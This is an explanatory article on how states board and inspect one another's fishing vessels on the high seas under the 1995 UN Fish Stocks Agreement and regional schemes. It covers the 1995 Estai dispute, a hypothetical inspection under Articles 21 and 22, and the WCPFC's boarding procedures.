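# High-Seas Boarding and Inspection of Fishing Vessels by Other States

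## Why does boarding another country's fishing vessel need a treaty?

In high-seas boarding and inspection, officers from one country (the inspecting state) board a fishing vessel registered in another (the flag state), in waters that belong to neither, to check whether the crew is following internationally agreed fishing rules. The officers may look at the catch, the nets and the logbook, but as a rule only the flag state may punish anyone. The main global treaty on the subject is the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, and several regional schemes work under it or alongside it.

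Under a very old rule, a ship on the high seas is generally subject only to the authority of the state whose flag it flies. Other states therefore generally need that state's consent to board its fishing vessels, which it can give by treaty. These treaties generally let foreign inspectors search a vessel but leave any charges to the flag state.

### The flag state's monopoly

A coastal country controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. The high seas begin beyond that zone, and no state has territorial authority there. Ships on the high seas are still subject to the law of their flag state. Under Article 92 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over its ships there, apart from exceptional cases that the Convention or another treaty expressly provides for.

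Article 110 allows a warship to board a foreign merchant or fishing vessel if the warship's officers have reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, or to suspect that the vessel has no nationality or secretly has the same nationality as the warship. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is due compensation. In a briefing on the Fish Stocks Agreement, United Nations officials (2002) described the acts listed in the article as the only exceptions to the flag state's authority.

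Article 110 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not list overfishing as a ground for boarding a foreign vessel. States jointly condemn piracy and slave trading, whereas every state is free to fish on the high seas, subject to a duty to cooperate on conservation. The diplomats who wrote the Convention knew that this duty was vague. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 March* (1995), they tried during ten years of talks to settle the problems of high-seas fishing, failed, and left them to the states concerned in each region. An officer therefore has no right to board a foreign trawler because its mesh looks too small unless the flag state has agreed, either on the spot or in advance. Article 110 allows boarding under powers that states grant one another by treaty, and fishing inspections rely on that exception.

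States address the vague duty through regional fisheries bodies, which are organisations of states that set fishing rules for a stretch of ocean. Their binding rules, called conservation measures, include catch limits for individual stocks, minimum mesh sizes and requirements to report positions. These measures bind only members, and in some bodies a member can opt out of a measure by formally objecting in time.

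Flag states have weak incentives to enforce such rules. They pay for the patrols and prosecutions, and their own fleets lose the catch, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else who fishes the stock. *International Regime for Fisheries on the High Seas* (Rengifo Lozano, 2001) describes the same problem among individual boats, where each crew has reason to fish harder than the stock can bear because a fish that one crew takes is no longer available to the others. A company that dislikes a fisheries body's rules can also re-register its vessel in a non-member country, whose government may have no patrol ship in that ocean and little interest in acquiring one. The United Nations briefing lists this reflagging to escape controls among the fishery problems that governments identified at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio.

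### Inspection by consent before 1995

Mutual inspection is much older than the Fish Stocks Agreement. In 1882 six North Sea states agreed that their naval cruisers could check one another's fishing boats, but that each country's courts would try its own offenders.

The most important scheme for later developments began in the Northwest Atlantic in 1971, when members of ICNAF, the region's fisheries commission, started joint enforcement. Inspectors from one member could board another's vessels, examine gear and catch, and report what they found to the flag state. When coastal countries extended their fishing zones to 200 miles later that decade, the members replaced ICNAF with the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages the stocks beyond the Canadian zone. NAFO's founding convention of 1978 kept the same arrangement. Members could board and inspect each other's vessels,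 but only the flag state could prosecute and punish violations, using the inspectors' evidence.

A Canadian inspector could therefore board a Spanish trawler on the high seas, measure its nets and write a report, but could not arrest the captain or bring the ship to a Canadian port for trial. If Spain did not act on the report, Canada could do little under the scheme beyond complaining through diplomatic channels. Countries outside NAFO had never consented to having their vessels inspected.

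By the early 1990s Canada had lost patience with this. Part of the Grand Banks, the shallow fishing grounds off Newfoundland, lies outside the 200-mile line, and fish cross that line. The cod stock collapsed, and the fishing moratorium of 1992 put nearly 30,000 people in Newfoundland out of work, as Rengifo Lozano recounts. The suspected causes of the collapse included foreign fleets beyond the line, Canada's own offshore trawlers, seals, scarce prey and colder water, but no one could establish how much each had contributed.

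### The arrest of the *Estai*

Canada made legal preparations ten months before it acted, as the International Court of Justice later described in *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998). On 10 May 1994 the government amended its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over conservation measures that Canada took against vessels in NAFO's high-seas area. On the same day it sent Parliament a bill allowing Canadian officers to board foreign fishing vessels there and, in some circumstances, to disable them by force. The bill became law two days later. The first regulations, of 25 May, covered stateless vessels and vessels flying six flags: Belize, the Cayman Islands, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone. They did not list Spain or Portugal, whose vessels fished under NAFO's rules as part of the European Union.

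That changed with a dispute over Greenland halibut, also called turbot. NAFO had set a total catch of 27,000 tonnes for 1995 and given Canada the largest share. The EU lodged an objection, which under NAFO's rules released it from its quota. On 3 March 1995 Canada extended its regulations to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, forbidding them to fish for turbot off Newfoundland for the rest of the year.

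Six days later, the patrol boat *Cape Roger* and two other government ships stopped the Spanish trawler *Estai* some 245 miles from the coast, according to Spain's application to the International Court of Justice. Rengifo Lozano writes that a Canadian vessel had first fired shots across the trawler's bows. Officers seized the ship, arrested its master and took both to St John's in Newfoundland, where they faced charges of illegal fishing. The authorities confiscated part of the catch and released the crew at once. The master left custody on 12 March on bail of C$8,000, and the owner recovered the ship on 15 March against a bond of C$500,000.

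Spain protested that Canada had broken the rule in Article 92. It had to invoke the rule as custom binding on all states because neither country had yet joined the Convention. The United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* show that Spain joined in 1997 and Canada in 2003. In its note, the European Community called the arrest illegal under both customary law and the NAFO convention. Canada replied that its inspectors had tried to board in line with international practice, that the *Estai* had resisted, and that the arrest was necessary to stop Spanish overfishing. The Europeans had the stronger argument on the NAFO convention, because the organisation's scheme let Canadian inspectors aboard but left any prosecution to the flag state.

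The confrontation went on for another month. According to Rengifo Lozano, Canadian patrol vessels cut the gear of one Spanish trawler and tried to arrest two more on 26 March, while Britain vetoed a firm condemnation by the EU's Council. Down To Earth's *Canada and the European Union silence their cannons in their face-off* reported that Spain sent three warships to protect its fleet and Canada sent a destroyer to support its patrol boats.

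Negotiators initialled a settlement on 16 April and signed it in Brussels on 20 April. Canada agreed to remove Spain and Portugal from its regulations, and the Attorney General dropped the prosecution. Canada returned the owner's bond, the bail with interest, and the confiscated fish or its value. In return, the EU accepted much closer supervision. *The turbot war*, an article from ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers, describes a pilot scheme to put an impartial observer on every EU or Canadian ship fishing on the high seas, and a quota of 10,000 tonnes for each side. The settlement also provided for more inspectors, trials of satellite tracking and a special class of major infringements. Each side kept its own view of the law. NAFO adopted the enforcement proposals that September, and they bound all its members from 29 November 1995.

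Spain had meanwhile sued Canada on 28 March, and it continued the case after the settlement. It argued that the dispute was about Canada's right to exercise jurisdiction over Spanish ships on the high seas, not about fish. On 4 December 1998 the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to five that it had no jurisdiction (press release, *Court declares that it has no jurisdiction to adjudicate upon the dispute*, 1998). It found that the dispute arose from conservation measures and their enforcement, and so fell within the exclusion that Canada had written in May 1994. It also held that the lawfulness of the arrest was a question for the merits and had no bearing on how to interpret the exclusion.

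So the International Court never decided whether Canada had acted legally, and most legal scholars doubt that it had. Rengifo Lozano reviews the possible defences, among them necessity, Spanish abuse of the freedom to fish, and the special interest of a coastal state in stocks that straddle its boundary. On the last of these, a 1958 convention allowed a coastal state to set its own conservation measures in the adjacent high seas if six months of negotiation produced no agreement, but the 1982 Convention contains no such power. Many people thought Canada's grievance was fair, but no treaty allowed it to act as it did, and even writers sympathetic to coastal states found no rule that would let one country use force on the high seas to make another meet its conservation duties.

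### What the quarrel did to the negotiations

Governments were already writing a treaty. In December 1992, the UN General Assembly had called a conference on straddling stocks, which live on both sides of a 200-mile line, and highly migratory stocks such as tuna. No single country can manage either kind. The conference's spring 1995 session opened in New York on 27 March, eighteen days after the arrest. Brian Tobin, Canada's fisheries minister, defended the seizure at the opening and told delegates that Canada "took no pride" in acting alone, The Independent reported.

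The conference papers suggest that the arrest of the *Estai* played at most a modest part in producing the boarding rules. Compliance and enforcement had been on the agenda since the first substantive session in July 1993, and the draft before delegates in March 1995, which dated from the previous August, already had an article on the subject. The arrest did not set the timetable either. In the United Nations' *Statement made by the Chairman of the Conference* (1995), the chairman, Satya Nandan of Fiji, reminded delegates that they had agreed at the end of the previous session to finish the work in two further meetings that year.

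The quarrel did make the talks more urgent and draw attention to them. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Nandan told the opening meeting that recent incidents on the high seas showed the urgent need for a solution, and he asked for restraint. ICSF observed that before the arrest, hardly anyone beyond experts and the governments involved had noticed the conference. The European protest note complained that the seizure undermined the talks.

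The delegates disagreed sharply about boarding, with coastal states on one side and distant-water fishing states, whose fleets work far from home, on the other. Panama wanted no boarding without the flag state's agreement. Thailand wanted enforcement to depend mainly on the flag state's approval, with some remedy if that state failed to act. Japan saw no need for a uniform scheme and preferred to let each regional body choose its methods. The United States pressed for access to the vessels of countries outside the regional bodies, and for a duty on the flag state to report back to the inspecting state. Brazil's delegate said the distant-water states still could not accept the need for inspection, and suggested borrowing from the rules already used in Antarctic waters.

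The hardest arguments took place in informal talks. Some delegates wanted to allow boarding only on well-founded suspicion. Others asked whether inspectors who found a violation should stay aboard, take control of the vessel, or leave while they waited for the flag state to answer. The participants broadly agreed that the flag state should have three working days to respond, and the final treaty kept that limit. They disagreed over "deemed consent", the idea that a flag state consents to action by the inspecting state if it doesn't respond. One delegate objected that a refusal to act is hardly tacit consent. Another answered that the idea had to stay until someone could guarantee that flag states would enforce the rules. Several fishing states, and some coastal ones, insisted that nobody should impose penalties without the flag state's consent.

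The Earth Negotiations Bulletin withheld the names of delegations in these talks, so it is hard to tell whether the *Estai* dispute influenced any particular government. Rengifo Lozano calls the dispute a "diplomatic catalyst" for a good legal outcome, which seems about right in the sense that it sped up an agreement whose elements already existed. The arrest showed what coastal states might do if the talks failed. The settlement, initialled four days after the session closed, showed that the EU could accept stricter inspection as long as the flag state kept control of prosecution.

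The conference adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement on 4 August 1995. Its parties consent in advance to boarding by one another's inspectors in waters that a regional body manages, and the flag state keeps the first right to take enforcement action.

### Who has joined

The Agreement needed thirty ratifications or accessions to enter into force. Malta supplied the thirtieth in November 2001, and the Agreement took effect on 11 December 2001 (i-law, *Conservation of Fish Stocks Agreement, 1995*). By July 2026 the United Nations counted 95 parties: 94 states and the EU. The United States was the third to ratify, in August 1996, although it has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention that the Agreement implements. Russia followed in 1997, Canada in 1999, Spain with the EU and most of its then members in December 2003, Japan in 2006 and South Korea in 2008. Sierra Leone, the newest party, joined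 in February 2026. It is one of the six flags that Canada singled out in 1994, of which Belize, Panama, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines are also parties in their own right.

China is the most important country outside the Agreement. It has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet, and it signed the Agreement in 1996 but has not ratified it. Peru, Mexico and Argentina are not parties either. Taiwan, which also has a major distant-water fleet, cannot ratify because the UN does not treat it as a state, so the negotiators included a clause that extends the Agreement to "fishing entities", the category under which Taiwan takes part in regional fisheries bodies as Chinese Taipei. Vessels from a country outside the Agreement can still be boarded under the rules of a regional body the country has joined, and China belongs to several in the Pacific whose rules provide for boarding.

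## What does the Fish Stocks Agreement let inspectors do, and where do their powers end?

Under Articles 21 and 22 of the Fish Stocks Agreement, inspectors may board a foreign fishing vessel without suspecting a violation, search it for breaches of the regional fishing rules and report what they find to its flag state. If they find a serious violation and the flag state does nothing, they may stay aboard and have the master take the vessel to port. They may not fine anyone, confiscate the catch or prosecute the crew unless the flag state authorises it.

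In a hypothetical case, the *Corvina* is a longliner, which catches tuna on a very long line with thousands of baited hooks. It flies the flag of Arvania, a country that has joined the Agreement. It meets a patrol ship from Kestria, another party to the Agreement, in an area of the high seas where a regional fisheries body sets the rules for tuna.

### Who may board whom

Under Article 21(1) of the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement, Kestria, as the inspecting state, must be a party to the Agreement and a member of the regional body, while Arvania, as the flag state, need only be a party to the Agreement. Kestria's officers may therefore board the *Corvina* even if Arvania never joined the regional body or voted on its rules.

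Under Articles 8 and 17, a party that stays outside a regional body must still either agree to apply the body's conservation measures or keep its vessels away from the stocks they cover. If Arvania has not agreed to apply the measures, the *Corvina* should not be fishing for tuna there.

Routine checks are lawful because Article 21(1) does not require a well-founded suspicion, although some delegates had wanted it to. Article 21(14) does require clear grounds in one situation, when a vessel breaks the rules on the high seas and then enters the inspecting state's own waters on the same trip.

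However, inspectors may check only whether the vessel is following the regional body's measures for straddling and highly migratory stocks, so Kestria could not use Article 21 to search the *Corvina* for drugs. According to i-law, which reproduces the states' declarations, France declared when it signed that Articles 21 and 22 apply only to fishing operations and that no one could extend them to ships engaged in transport.

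To prepare, Kestria must tell every state whose vessels fish in the region what identification its inspectors carry, and mark its patrol ship clearly as a government vessel. When it joins the Agreement, Arvania must name an authority to receive notifications. Swan (2024) notes in *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*, a guide written for the UN, that the General Assembly has urged parties to carry out these duties, which suggests that some have not.

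Each regional body was supposed to write detailed boarding procedures within two years of the Agreement's adoption, by August 1997. Where a body has no procedures, inspectors follow Articles 21 and 22 directly, so members cannot block boarding by never agreeing on a scheme. A paper given to delegates of ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, in 2024 made this point.

### The inspection

Because treaties bind states rather than ships' masters, Article 22(3) requires Arvania to ensure that its masters let inspectors board promptly and safely, help them, and do not obstruct or intimidate them. Arvania would normally write these duties into its fishing law or the *Corvina*'s licence. If the inspection takes a long time, the master must also provide reasonable facilities, including food and accommodation where appropriate.

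Once aboard, Kestria's officers show their credentials and a copy of the rules they are checking the vessel against. Kestria must start notifying Arvania at the same time, but the notice is not a request for permission. The master may contact Arvania's authorities throughout, and the inspectors may not interfere.

Article 22(2) lets the inspectors examine the vessel, its licence, gear, equipment, records and facilities, the fish and fish products aboard, and any documents they need to verify compliance. On the *Corvina* they might look at the hooks, open the freezers, check the satellite transmitter that reports the vessel's position, and compare the tuna in the hold with the logbook.

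Inspectors must follow accepted safety practice, disturb the fishing as little as possible and, where practicable, avoid spoiling the catch. Article 21(10) also forbids inspections that amount to harassment. The Agreement does not define harassment or limit how often a vessel may be boarded, so a complaint would probably depend on the pattern of boardings. Kestria would find it hard to defend boarding the *Corvina* three times in a week if it found nothing and inspected no other country's vessels.

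At the end of the inspection, the inspectors write a report and give copies to the master and to Arvania. The master can have objections or a statement included in the report. If the inspectors find no evidence of a serious violation, they must leave promptly.

### What happens after a finding

Suppose the inspectors find that the *Corvina*'s buoys lack the required markings. If they have clear grounds to believe that the vessel has broken a conservation measure, Kestria must secure the evidence where appropriate and promptly notify Arvania of the alleged violation, after which the officers leave.

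Now suppose instead that the logbook records 12 tonnes of bigeye tuna and the hold contains about 20. That is probably a serious violation, and it opens the way to stronger powers. Article 21(11) lists these serious violations:

- fishing without a valid licence from the flag state;
- failing to keep the accurate catch records that the regional body requires, or seriously misreporting the catch;
- fishing in a closed area or season, without a quota, or after the quota has run out;
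- targeting a stock that is under a moratorium or a fishing ban;
- using prohibited gear;
- falsifying or hiding a vessel's markings, identity or registration;
- hiding, tampering with or disposing of evidence;
- committing several violations that together show serious disregard for the rules;
- any other violation that the regional body adds to the list.

Misreporting a catch counts as a serious violation only if the misreporting is itself serious. Failing to keep accurate catch records has no such threshold, so on a literal reading a sloppy logbook could qualify. The list of serious violations doesn't include refusing to let inspectors aboard, although a regional body can add it.

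Arvania has three working days to respond after receiving the notification, unless the regional body has set a different period. If the notification arrives on a Thursday, Arvania has until the following Tuesday. It must either investigate the case itself or authorise Kestria to investigate.

If Arvania takes the case, Article 19 requires it to investigate immediately and fully. If there is enough evidence, it must refer the case to its authorities with a view to bringing proceedings, and detain the vessel where appropriate. Penalties must be severe enough to discourage violations and must deprive offenders of what they gained, though Swan points out that they need not be criminal. If a serious violation is established, the *Corvina* may not fish on the high seas until it has complied with any sanctions Arvania imposed. Arvania must also tell Kestria how the investigation ended and what action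 it took.

If Arvania hands over the investigation, Kestria reports its results and Arvania decides on enforcement. Article 21(7) also allows Arvania to delegate part of the enforcement. For example, Arvania might authorise Kestria to seize the unrecorded tuna but leave the master's prosecution to Arvanian courts.

The main weakness in this procedure is that the three-day limit applies only to the first response. After that, the Agreement requires Arvania to act "without delay", "promptly" and "expeditiously", but sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. A flag state can meet the three-day limit with a short message announcing an inquiry, then take years to complete it.

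### The power to take a vessel to port

Article 21(8) gives inspectors their strongest power. It applies when the flag state has failed to respond or take the required action and the inspectors have clear grounds to believe that the vessel committed a serious violation. If Arvania has not answered by Tuesday evening, Kestria's inspectors may remain on the *Corvina*, secure evidence and require the master to help with further investigation, including, where appropriate, by bringing the vessel to the nearest suitable port. Kestria must immediately tell Arvania which port, and the countries involved must look after the crew, whatever their nationality.

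The 1995 argument about "deemed consent" ended with a rule that the inspecting state may investigate further if the flag state does not respond, but nothing in Article 21(8) allows it to punish. Kestria could unload the *Corvina*'s hold in port and weigh the fish, but it would still need Arvania's authorisation to fine the owner or try the master under this article. Canada's prosecution of the *Estai*'s master would therefore have gone beyond the Agreement even if Spain had ignored every message.

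The negotiators left two practical points unclear. The first is whether inspectors may stay on board while they wait for the flag state's answer. Article 22(1) requires them to leave promptly if they find no evidence of a serious violation, which implies that they may stay if they do find some, but Article 21(8) expressly allows them to remain only after the flag state has failed to act. The second is what happens if the master refuses to sail to port. The inspectors may "require" the master's help, and Article 21(12) mentions vessels under the inspecting state's direction, but no provision plainly allows officers to take the helm.

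Arvania can also take the case back. Under Article 21(12), a flag state may act on an alleged violation at any time. If the vessel is under the inspecting state's direction, that state must release it on request and hand over full information about its investigation. According to a 2002 United Nations briefing, a flag state's decision to meet its responsibilities overrides any action the inspecting state has begun. So even if the *Corvina* were halfway to a Kestrian port when Arvania decided to act, Kestria would have to release it at Arvania's request.

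There seems to be no documented case of inspectors using Article 21(8) to bring a vessel to port because its flag state failed to act, but the records are too scattered to rule one out. According to Swan, nobody routinely consolidates reports on how states and regional bodies carry out boarding schemes. Swan also cites a 2005 paper by Lodge and Nandan, which found that boardings were difficult and dangerous and that very few states could carry them out.

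States may never have used this power, which would not be surprising. A flag state can prevent its use by replying promptly. An inspecting state that goes ahead has to keep officers on a foreign vessel for days and perhaps sail a long way to port, and it may then have to release the vessel. The power may still encourage flag states to answer on time, but that effect is hard to measure without a record of cases.

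If the alleged violation is not serious and Arvania does not respond, Kestria has no comparable power. It can raise the matter in the regional body, and under Article 20(7) its members may take lawful steps to deter an offending vessel from fishing in the region until its flag state acts. Kestria can also begin dispute proceedings. Article 30 extends the Law of the Sea Convention's dispute procedures to all parties to the Agreement, including those that never joined the Convention.

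### Refusals, force and liability

If the *Corvina*'s master turns the inspectors away, Article 22(4) requires Arvania to order the master to submit to the inspection immediately. If the master still refuses, Arvania must suspend the vessel's authorisation to fish, order it straight back to port and tell Kestria what it has done. Arvania does not have to order an immediate inspection if accepted safety practice requires a delay, for instance because the sea is too rough to bring a small boat alongside.

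Losing its authorisation is a heavy penalty for a fishing vessel, but the flag state has to impose it, and a government that neglects its other duties may neglect this one too.

Inspectors must avoid force except as far as they need it for their own safety and where someone obstructs their work. Even then, they may use no more than is reasonable. The English text joins the two conditions with "and", so it is arguable whether both must be met or either is enough. Inspectors could break open a locked freezer when nobody is threatening them only if obstruction alone is enough. If a vessel refuses boarding, the better reading is that inspectors should go to the flag state first, because Article 22(4) deals with refusals specifically and assigns the remedy to that state, though some might treat the refusal as obstruction and use force to get aboard.

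In the *Saiga* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered the Agreement's limit on force, although the treaty was not yet in effect. The case concerned a tanker that Guinea had arrested. Swan recounts that Guinean officers fired indiscriminately on deck without evidence that the crew had used or threatened force, badly injuring two people and damaging equipment in the engine and radio rooms. The tribunal ruled that Guinea had used excessive force and violated the rights of the flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

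Action against a vessel must also be proportionate to the violation. Under Article 21(18), the inspecting state is liable for damage or loss if it acts unlawfully or does more than was reasonably necessary given the information it had. Inspectors do not need to suspect a violation before boarding a fishing vessel, so the *Corvina*'s owner has no claim merely because the officers found nothing, unlike the owner of a ship wrongly suspected of piracy. The owner might have a claim if the officers left the freezers open and the tuna spoiled.

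Stateless vessels have much less protection. Under Article 21(17), any state that has reasonable grounds to suspect that a fishing vessel on the high seas is stateless may board and inspect it. If the evidence supports the suspicion, the boarding state may take whatever action international law allows, though the Agreement does not specify what that includes. The three-day procedure does not apply because there is no flag state to notify.

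The Agreement has a separate rule for vessels suspected of poaching in a coastal state's zone and then leaving for the high seas. Under Article 20(6), the flag state must investigate if the coastal state asks, and may authorise a boarding. States debated the order of these steps. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Uruguay, supported by Peru, wanted authorisation to board to come first. Japan, supported by the United States, China and New Zealand, preferred to start with general cooperation and keep boarding as a last resort.

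### Ways to narrow the right

Under Article 21(15), members of a regional body can limit boarding among themselves if the body has already set up an alternative mechanism that effectively ensures compliance with its rules. For example, if a body put independent observers on every vessel and tracked all vessels by satellite, its members might agree that routine boardings were unnecessary.

The mechanism has to work in practice, so having observers on paper is not enough, although the Agreement does not specify who judges whether it works. The members also have to agree to the restriction, and it applies only "as between themselves", so vessels from a party outside the body would remain open to boarding under Article 21(1). Members could therefore spare one another and inspect only outsiders, even though Article 21(2) forbids boarding procedures that discriminate against non-members.

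A state acting alone has less freedom to change how the Agreement applies to it. Article 42 prohibits reservations, which let a state accept a treaty but exclude some of its terms. Article 43 allows a state to declare how it understands the text, as long as the declaration does not change the text's legal effect. A declaration can easily amount to a reservation, and according to a United Nations report, the General Assembly called on states to make sure that theirs did not.

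When China signed the agreement, it made a statement about two provisions. On Article 21(7), it said that when a flag state permits an inspecting state to enforce the rules, the inspecting state must keep to the manner and scope set out in that permission. This adds little, since the article already limits enforcement to what the flag state specifies.

China would restrict the use of force more tightly than the Agreement does. In the statement that i-law reproduces, China accepts compulsory measures only when violence by crew members both endangers inspectors whose authorisation has been duly verified and obstructs their work. Under this position, inspectors may then act only against the people committing the violence, not against the vessel or the rest of the crew. The Agreement refers to obstruction rather than violence and contains no rule exempting the vessel. On China's reading, a crew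 could block an inspection by locking the hold and sitting in front of it, and the inspectors would have no right to use force.

China's statement looks more like a change to the Agreement's text than an explanation of it. This would matter only if China ratified the Agreement and repeated the statement. Other parties could then object that Article 43 does not allow it.

The European Community's declarations on ratifying in 2003 matter more immediately because it is a party. It holds that once a flag state declares its intention to exercise its authority over a vessel, the inspecting state must stop exercising its own powers under Article 21. It also holds that a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, made under the flag state's legal system, does not count as a failure to act.

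The Community's first point is close to Article 21(12), which already requires release at the flag state's request. The second is more doubtful. Article 19 does leave the flag state to judge whether it has enough evidence, so a prosecutor may properly drop a weak case. But on the Community's reading, a prosecutor could also drop a strong case for policy reasons, and the inspectors would still have no right to take the vessel to port. Norway declared that it does not consider itself bound by other parties' declarations of this kind, while Canada and Russia rejected any that would change the Agreement's effect. These responses don't settle which readings go too far, so a court or tribunal would have to decide that in a dispute.

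### Can Article 21 reach states that stayed outside?

Lawyers have disagreed about how far Article 21 reaches, partly because they use "third state" in two senses. It can mean a state that has joined the Agreement but not the regional body whose rules the inspectors enforce, or a state that has not joined the Agreement at all. The usual rule, known as *pacta tertiis*, is that a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent.

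Boarding vessels from the first group does not break that rule because, as Franckx (2000) points out in *Pacta Tertiis and the Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions*, these states agreed in advance to let others inspect their vessels. During the talks in April 1995, the delegate of Norway, one of the keenest coastal states, likewise said that enforcement would take place between the parties "on the basis of consent".

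States can agree to follow rules that others will write later. A critic could still object that Arvania's consent is unusually open-ended, because Arvania may have to obey a catch limit that the regional body adopted years after Arvania joined the Agreement, at a meeting where it had no vote. But Article 8 gives states with a real interest in a fishery the right to join the body. The political objection is stronger. Rayfuse (1999), in *The United Nations Agreement on Straddling and Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, observes that the Agreement does not solve the problem of dividing up the catch, and that existing members can always tell a newcomer that there is no fish to spare. This gives a state good reason to hesitate before joining the Agreement, but it does not cancel the consent of a state that has already joined.

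The second group is the harder case. The Chilean jurist Francisco Orrego Vicuña argued that the Agreement can be seen as creating an "objective regime", a treaty system that governs all states, whether or not they have joined. If so, a regional body's rules could bind every fleet in its waters. This would be useful because vessels could no longer escape the rules by reflagging.

Rayfuse rejects this view but sets out the case for it. More than 105 states took part in the conference, which aimed to protect a common interest. Much of the Agreement places duties on "States", not only "States Parties". It also extends to fishing entities such as Taiwan, which cannot join. The two-year deadline for regional procedures ran from the text's adoption, not its entry into force, which suggests that boarding might begin whether or not any state had ratified.

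The argument from wording fails on the most important provision, Article 21(1). Rayfuse writes that "States Parties" appears only in clauses near the end of the Agreement, but that provision uses "State Party" for both the inspecting state and the flag state, and Franckx relies on this language. The argument from the two-year deadline also fails, because the deadline determines which procedures inspectors follow when they board under Article 21(1), which covers only the vessels of parties.

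The negotiating history supports this reading. Late in the talks, Japan worried that the word "State" in the enforcement articles might affect countries that did not join. According to Rayfuse, the chairman replied that the conference understood those articles to apply only to parties. Article 33 also directs parties to encourage other states to join, which would be strange if the treaty already bound them.

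Finally, boarding may have become customary law, which can bind even states that have not signed a treaty. Franckx found no such custom in 2000. States had carefully negotiated each exception to the flag state's authority, apparently to avoid creating a general rule. In 1992, Italy's highest court refused to recognise a custom even for boarding suspected drug traffickers. Rayfuse, writing at about the same time as Franckx, thought it too early to tell where practice would lead.

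The Agreement has many more parties now, but that alone does not create a customary rule binding other countries. The best evidence of such a rule would be inspectors boarding vessels from countries that had accepted neither the Agreement nor a regional scheme, and those countries accepting that they had no right to object. Boardings of Chinese vessels under the Pacific schemes are not evidence of one, because China consented to those schemes' rules. Parties can lawfully deter outsiders in other ways, such as refusing to let them land their catch. But if Arvania had joined neither the Agreement nor the regional body, Kestria would need Arvania's permission to board the *Corvina*.

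Taiwan's position is less certain. Article 1(3), the clause on fishing entities, seems to cover the boarding rules. But Article 17(3) requires members of regional bodies to "request" the cooperation of these entities, with the aim that they apply the measures in practice. That wording would be odd if the entities were already bound. Chen (2014), in *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries*, finds that the difference between fishing entities and states creates ambiguities, especially in enforcement at sea. An inspecting state has a stronger legal basis if it relies on the commitments Taiwan has made within a regional body.

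## How do the regional boarding schemes differ?

The three Pacific schemes are very similar. The WCPFC, which manages tuna in the western and central Pacific, wrote its procedures in 2006, and the North Pacific body (NPFC) and South Pacific body (SPRFMO) later adopted most of the wording. All three normally give inspectors four hours to finish and leave punishment to the flag state, but they differ on the use of force and some deadlines. NAFO and two other bodies have older schemes. As of 2025, the tuna bodies for the Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the eastern Pacific had no modern scheme covering all their high-seas fisheries.

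### How the western Pacific scheme binds its members

Article 26 of the WCPFC's founding Convention gave members two years from June 2004 to agree on boarding procedures or on another mechanism that would ensure compliance just as effectively. If they agreed on neither, Articles 21 and 22 of the Fish Stocks Agreement would apply among them as if they were part of the Convention. The members adopted procedures, known as CMM 2006-08, in Apia, Samoa, in December 2006, about six months after the deadline.

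Article 26 also makes it lawful to board the vessels of members that never joined the Fish Stocks Agreement, such as China. When China joined the Convention, it accepted that the Commission would set boarding procedures and promised that Chinese vessels would submit to them. The procedures repeat this duty for every member, whatever other treaties it has joined. A WCPFC member that votes against a measure can ask a panel to review it, but cannot exempt itself by objecting, the way the EU did from its NAFO turbot quota in 1995.

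Inspectors who board a Chinese vessel have only the powers in the WCPFC's own rules. Those rules do not include the power in Article 21(8) of the Fish Stocks Agreement to have a vessel taken to port, and they require inspectors to leave promptly once the inspection is complete. Parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement can probably still use Article 21(8) against each other's vessels in the western Pacific. But if China does not answer an inspecting state's messages about a Chinese longliner, that state can only complain to the Commission.

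The 2006 procedures remained in force for 19 years. Korea's *Proposed Amendments to Conservation and Management Measure on Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2025) requested one change, to a list of vessels that inspectors may board first. The list included vessels without an observer, an independent person who records the catch. South Korea wanted to include these vessels only if they also lacked a working electronic monitoring system, which typically uses cameras to record the fishing. It argued that this would encourage owners to install such systems, and noted that the list was not legally binding.

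The Commission agreed to a new version, CMM 2025-07, in Manila in December 2025, and it took effect on 3 February 2026. The inspectors' powers and the flag state's duties did not change.

The Commission's next session, which closed in Port Vila, Vanuatu, in December 2026, seems not to have changed the procedures. According to the Pacific Islands News Association's *WCPFC23 closes with progress on bigeye tuna and interim arrangements* (2026), the main results were a target level for the bigeye tuna stock and an interim arrangement for South Pacific albacore. The boarding items that the WCPFC secretariat had submitted to the compliance committee in September were voluntary guides for inspectors, not amendments to the rules.

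### A boarding under the WCPFC rules

Under CMM 2025-07, reproduced in full in WCPFC's *Provisional Meeting Outcomes and Attachments* (2025), a country that wants to inspect must first enter its patrol ships and the authority that employs its inspectors in a public register. It must describe each ship, supply a photograph and radio call sign, and confirm that the ship is clearly marked as a government vessel. It must also confirm that the inspectors are trained and know both the fishery and the rules. Officers from an unregistered ship have no authority to board under the scheme. A navy ship may carry the inspectors, but they must be fully trained in fisheries enforcement or authorized under national law to carry it out.

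Countries without ocean-going patrol ships can take part by placing their inspectors on another country's registered ship, and the procedures encourage such arrangements.

On the high seas, the patrol ship flies the Commission's inspection flag. Before boarding, it tries to reach the fishing vessel by radio, identifies itself and tells the master that it intends to board under the Commission's authority. The patrol ship's government also starts notifying the flag state, but does not have to wait for an answer. If the two crews have no common language, the inspectors use the Commission's multilingual questionnaire.

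The inspectors carry identity cards and a copy of the relevant rules. They may examine the same things as under the Fish Stocks Agreement, which has no time limit, but they must finish within four hours unless they find evidence of a serious violation. Inspectors checking a freezer full of tuna against a logbook may therefore have to estimate the weight rather than measure it.

Before leaving, the inspectors give the master an interim report, and the master can add objections to it. The full report must reach the flag state and the Commission within three full working days. If the inspecting state cannot meet that deadline, it must tell the flag state when the report will arrive.

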